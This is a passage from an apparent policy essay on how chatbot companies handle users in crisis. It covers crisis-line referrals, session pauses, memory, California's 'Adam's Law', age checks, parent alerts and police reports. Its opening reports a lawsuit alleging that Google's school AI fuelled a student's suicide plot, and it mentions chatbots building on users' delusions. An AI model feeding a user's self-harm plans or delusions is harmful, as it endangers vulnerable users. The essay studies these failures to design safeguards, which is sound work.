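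Also, because Emma lives in North Carolina, a judge may doubt that California's legislature meant to protect her. Her lawyers can answer that the law lets any "person" injured by a violation sue, and that Google is a California company. Finally, the law requires a company to have a protocol, but a company could have one that often fails. If Google's protocol showed Emma a hotline and then let the conversation continue, the court would have to decide whether that was enough. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the case has moved to federal court, and no judge has ruled on these questions.

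### Referrals, pauses and memory

Referring a user to a crisis line is the least intrusive measure, because nobody else has to read the conversation and a user who doesn't need the number can ignore it. Google said in 2026 that Gemini would direct users to a hotline when a conversation suggested a possible crisis (KQED, *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*). The lawsuits are a poor measure of whether referrals work, because people who called the number and lived have no reason to sue. They cover cases like that of Adam Raine, who allegedly received more than a hundred referrals. But a referral that replaces a real answer can discourage someone from seeking help, because a person who gets the same paragraph every time he mentions despair may stop mentioning it.

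Pausing or ending a conversation is blunt, but it can help because a long exchange that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong, and a fresh start can break the pattern. Emma's question about her addiction suggests that some users would welcome an interruption. According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026), Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills in September 2026 that include limits on chatbot sessions. But a pause just after a user has said he wants to die leaves him alone at the worst moment. A company would do better to end the role-play or shared delusion and have the model keep talking to him in a new conversation that carries over only what he said about dying.

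Memory causes a similar difficulty. Without it, a chatbot can't build on a delusion the user described last month or act like a partner who has missed the user, and the company holds less private information. But OpenAI says some risks become clear only from a pattern across conversations. A company that keeps no record will treat a boy's tenth mention of suicide as his first. The company could resolve most of this conflict by keeping a short record of serious warning signs for safety and preventing the chatbot from using other memories to seem intimate. Users might reasonably dislike such a record, so the company should tell them it exists and delete it after a fixed time.

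Limits on companion personas intrude less on privacy, though some lonely adults would lose something they value. The limits are easiest to justify for children, and California has begun with them. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that OpenAI helped negotiate a law named after Raine. The state senate had approved an earlier version 39–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Newsom signed the final version on 10 September. It replaces SB 243's rules for minors with stricter ones, most of which begin in July 2027. Companies will have to switch off memory and push notifications by default in chatbots for children, and assess the risks to children before releasing a new model.

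### Checking ages and telling parents

Special rules for children work only if the company knows which users are children. Adam's Law requires a company either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong explain that phones will send each app the user's age bracket. For people who use a website, the proposed state regulations allow a face scan, an identity document, or cryptographic methods that confirm only whether someone is a minor. They don't let the company rely on the user's word, which is sensible because a lonely fifteen-year-old has good reason to lie. But a face scan is a lot to ask of an adult who wants to talk anonymously about suicide, and the cryptographic methods are much better for that user. Emma was using a school account, so no check should have been necessary in her case.

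Alerts to parents have had one striking success, if the account of Emma's rescue is accurate. The alert worked because it reached people who could get to her, which no message on her screen could have done. It nearly failed because it went to someone who no longer worked at the school. A detector that reacts to the word "funeral" will also raise false alarms, such as when a girl's grandfather has just died.

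OpenAI's version gives parents less information. They can link their account to a teenager's but can't read the conversations. The company may notify them if its software and reviewers both detect signs of acute distress, but it tells them only what they need to keep the teenager safe. This is a reasonable compromise for most families. An alert could be disastrous, though, for a boy whose father beats him, or for a girl who is suicidal because she is gay and her parents would throw her out. Teenagers who know about the alerts may also confide in a service that doesn't send them.

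Adam's Law requires a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm to either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. This choice lets the company avoid alerting a parent when home is dangerous, but it also lets the company always choose the crisis line, which is cheaper and leads to fewer complaints. A better rule would make notifying the parent the default and let trained staff choose someone else if the conversation suggests that home is dangerous.

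OpenAI said in April that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact whom it could notify. The user's consent removes most of the privacy objection. But someone like Sophie Rottenberg, who hid her suicidal thoughts from everyone close to her, might never name anyone, so the company should ask users to choose a contact while they are well.

### Calling the police

A report to the police is the only measure that can protect someone outside the conversation, but it also does the most damage when it is wrong. In the example above, reports based on one review would send officers to 9,000 harmless people, some of them psychotic and frightened, and a few of those visits could end with an officer shooting someone.

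Reports could also keep people from asking for help. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states as they adopted different versions of the *Tarasoff* rule. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), he estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn victims raised homicides by 5 percent, perhaps because patients hid their violent thoughts or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is one study, and states that passed such laws may have differed in other ways. A person who stops confiding in a chatbot also loses less than one who stops seeing a therapist. Still, the study is good reason not to assume that more reports mean fewer deaths.

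A company should call the police about a suicide risk only when someone appears to be in the middle of an attempt and nobody else can reach him. It shouldn't wait until it is nearly sure before reporting a risk of violence. A one-in-twelve chance that someone is planning a massacre is high enough to justify a careful visit from an officer, though far too low to justify a raid. If several of the dozen people who read Van Rootselaar's conversations thought she meant what she wrote, OpenAI should probably have called the police.

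Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor writing after the shooting, wants companies first to publish their standards for escalating a case and the total number of reports they make to the authorities each year. Governments could then set uniform rules if those standards proved too strict. The totals would be more useful if police also recorded how many reports led them to a real plan. Legislators could then use a measured figure instead of the invented one in twelve when deciding how many reports to require.
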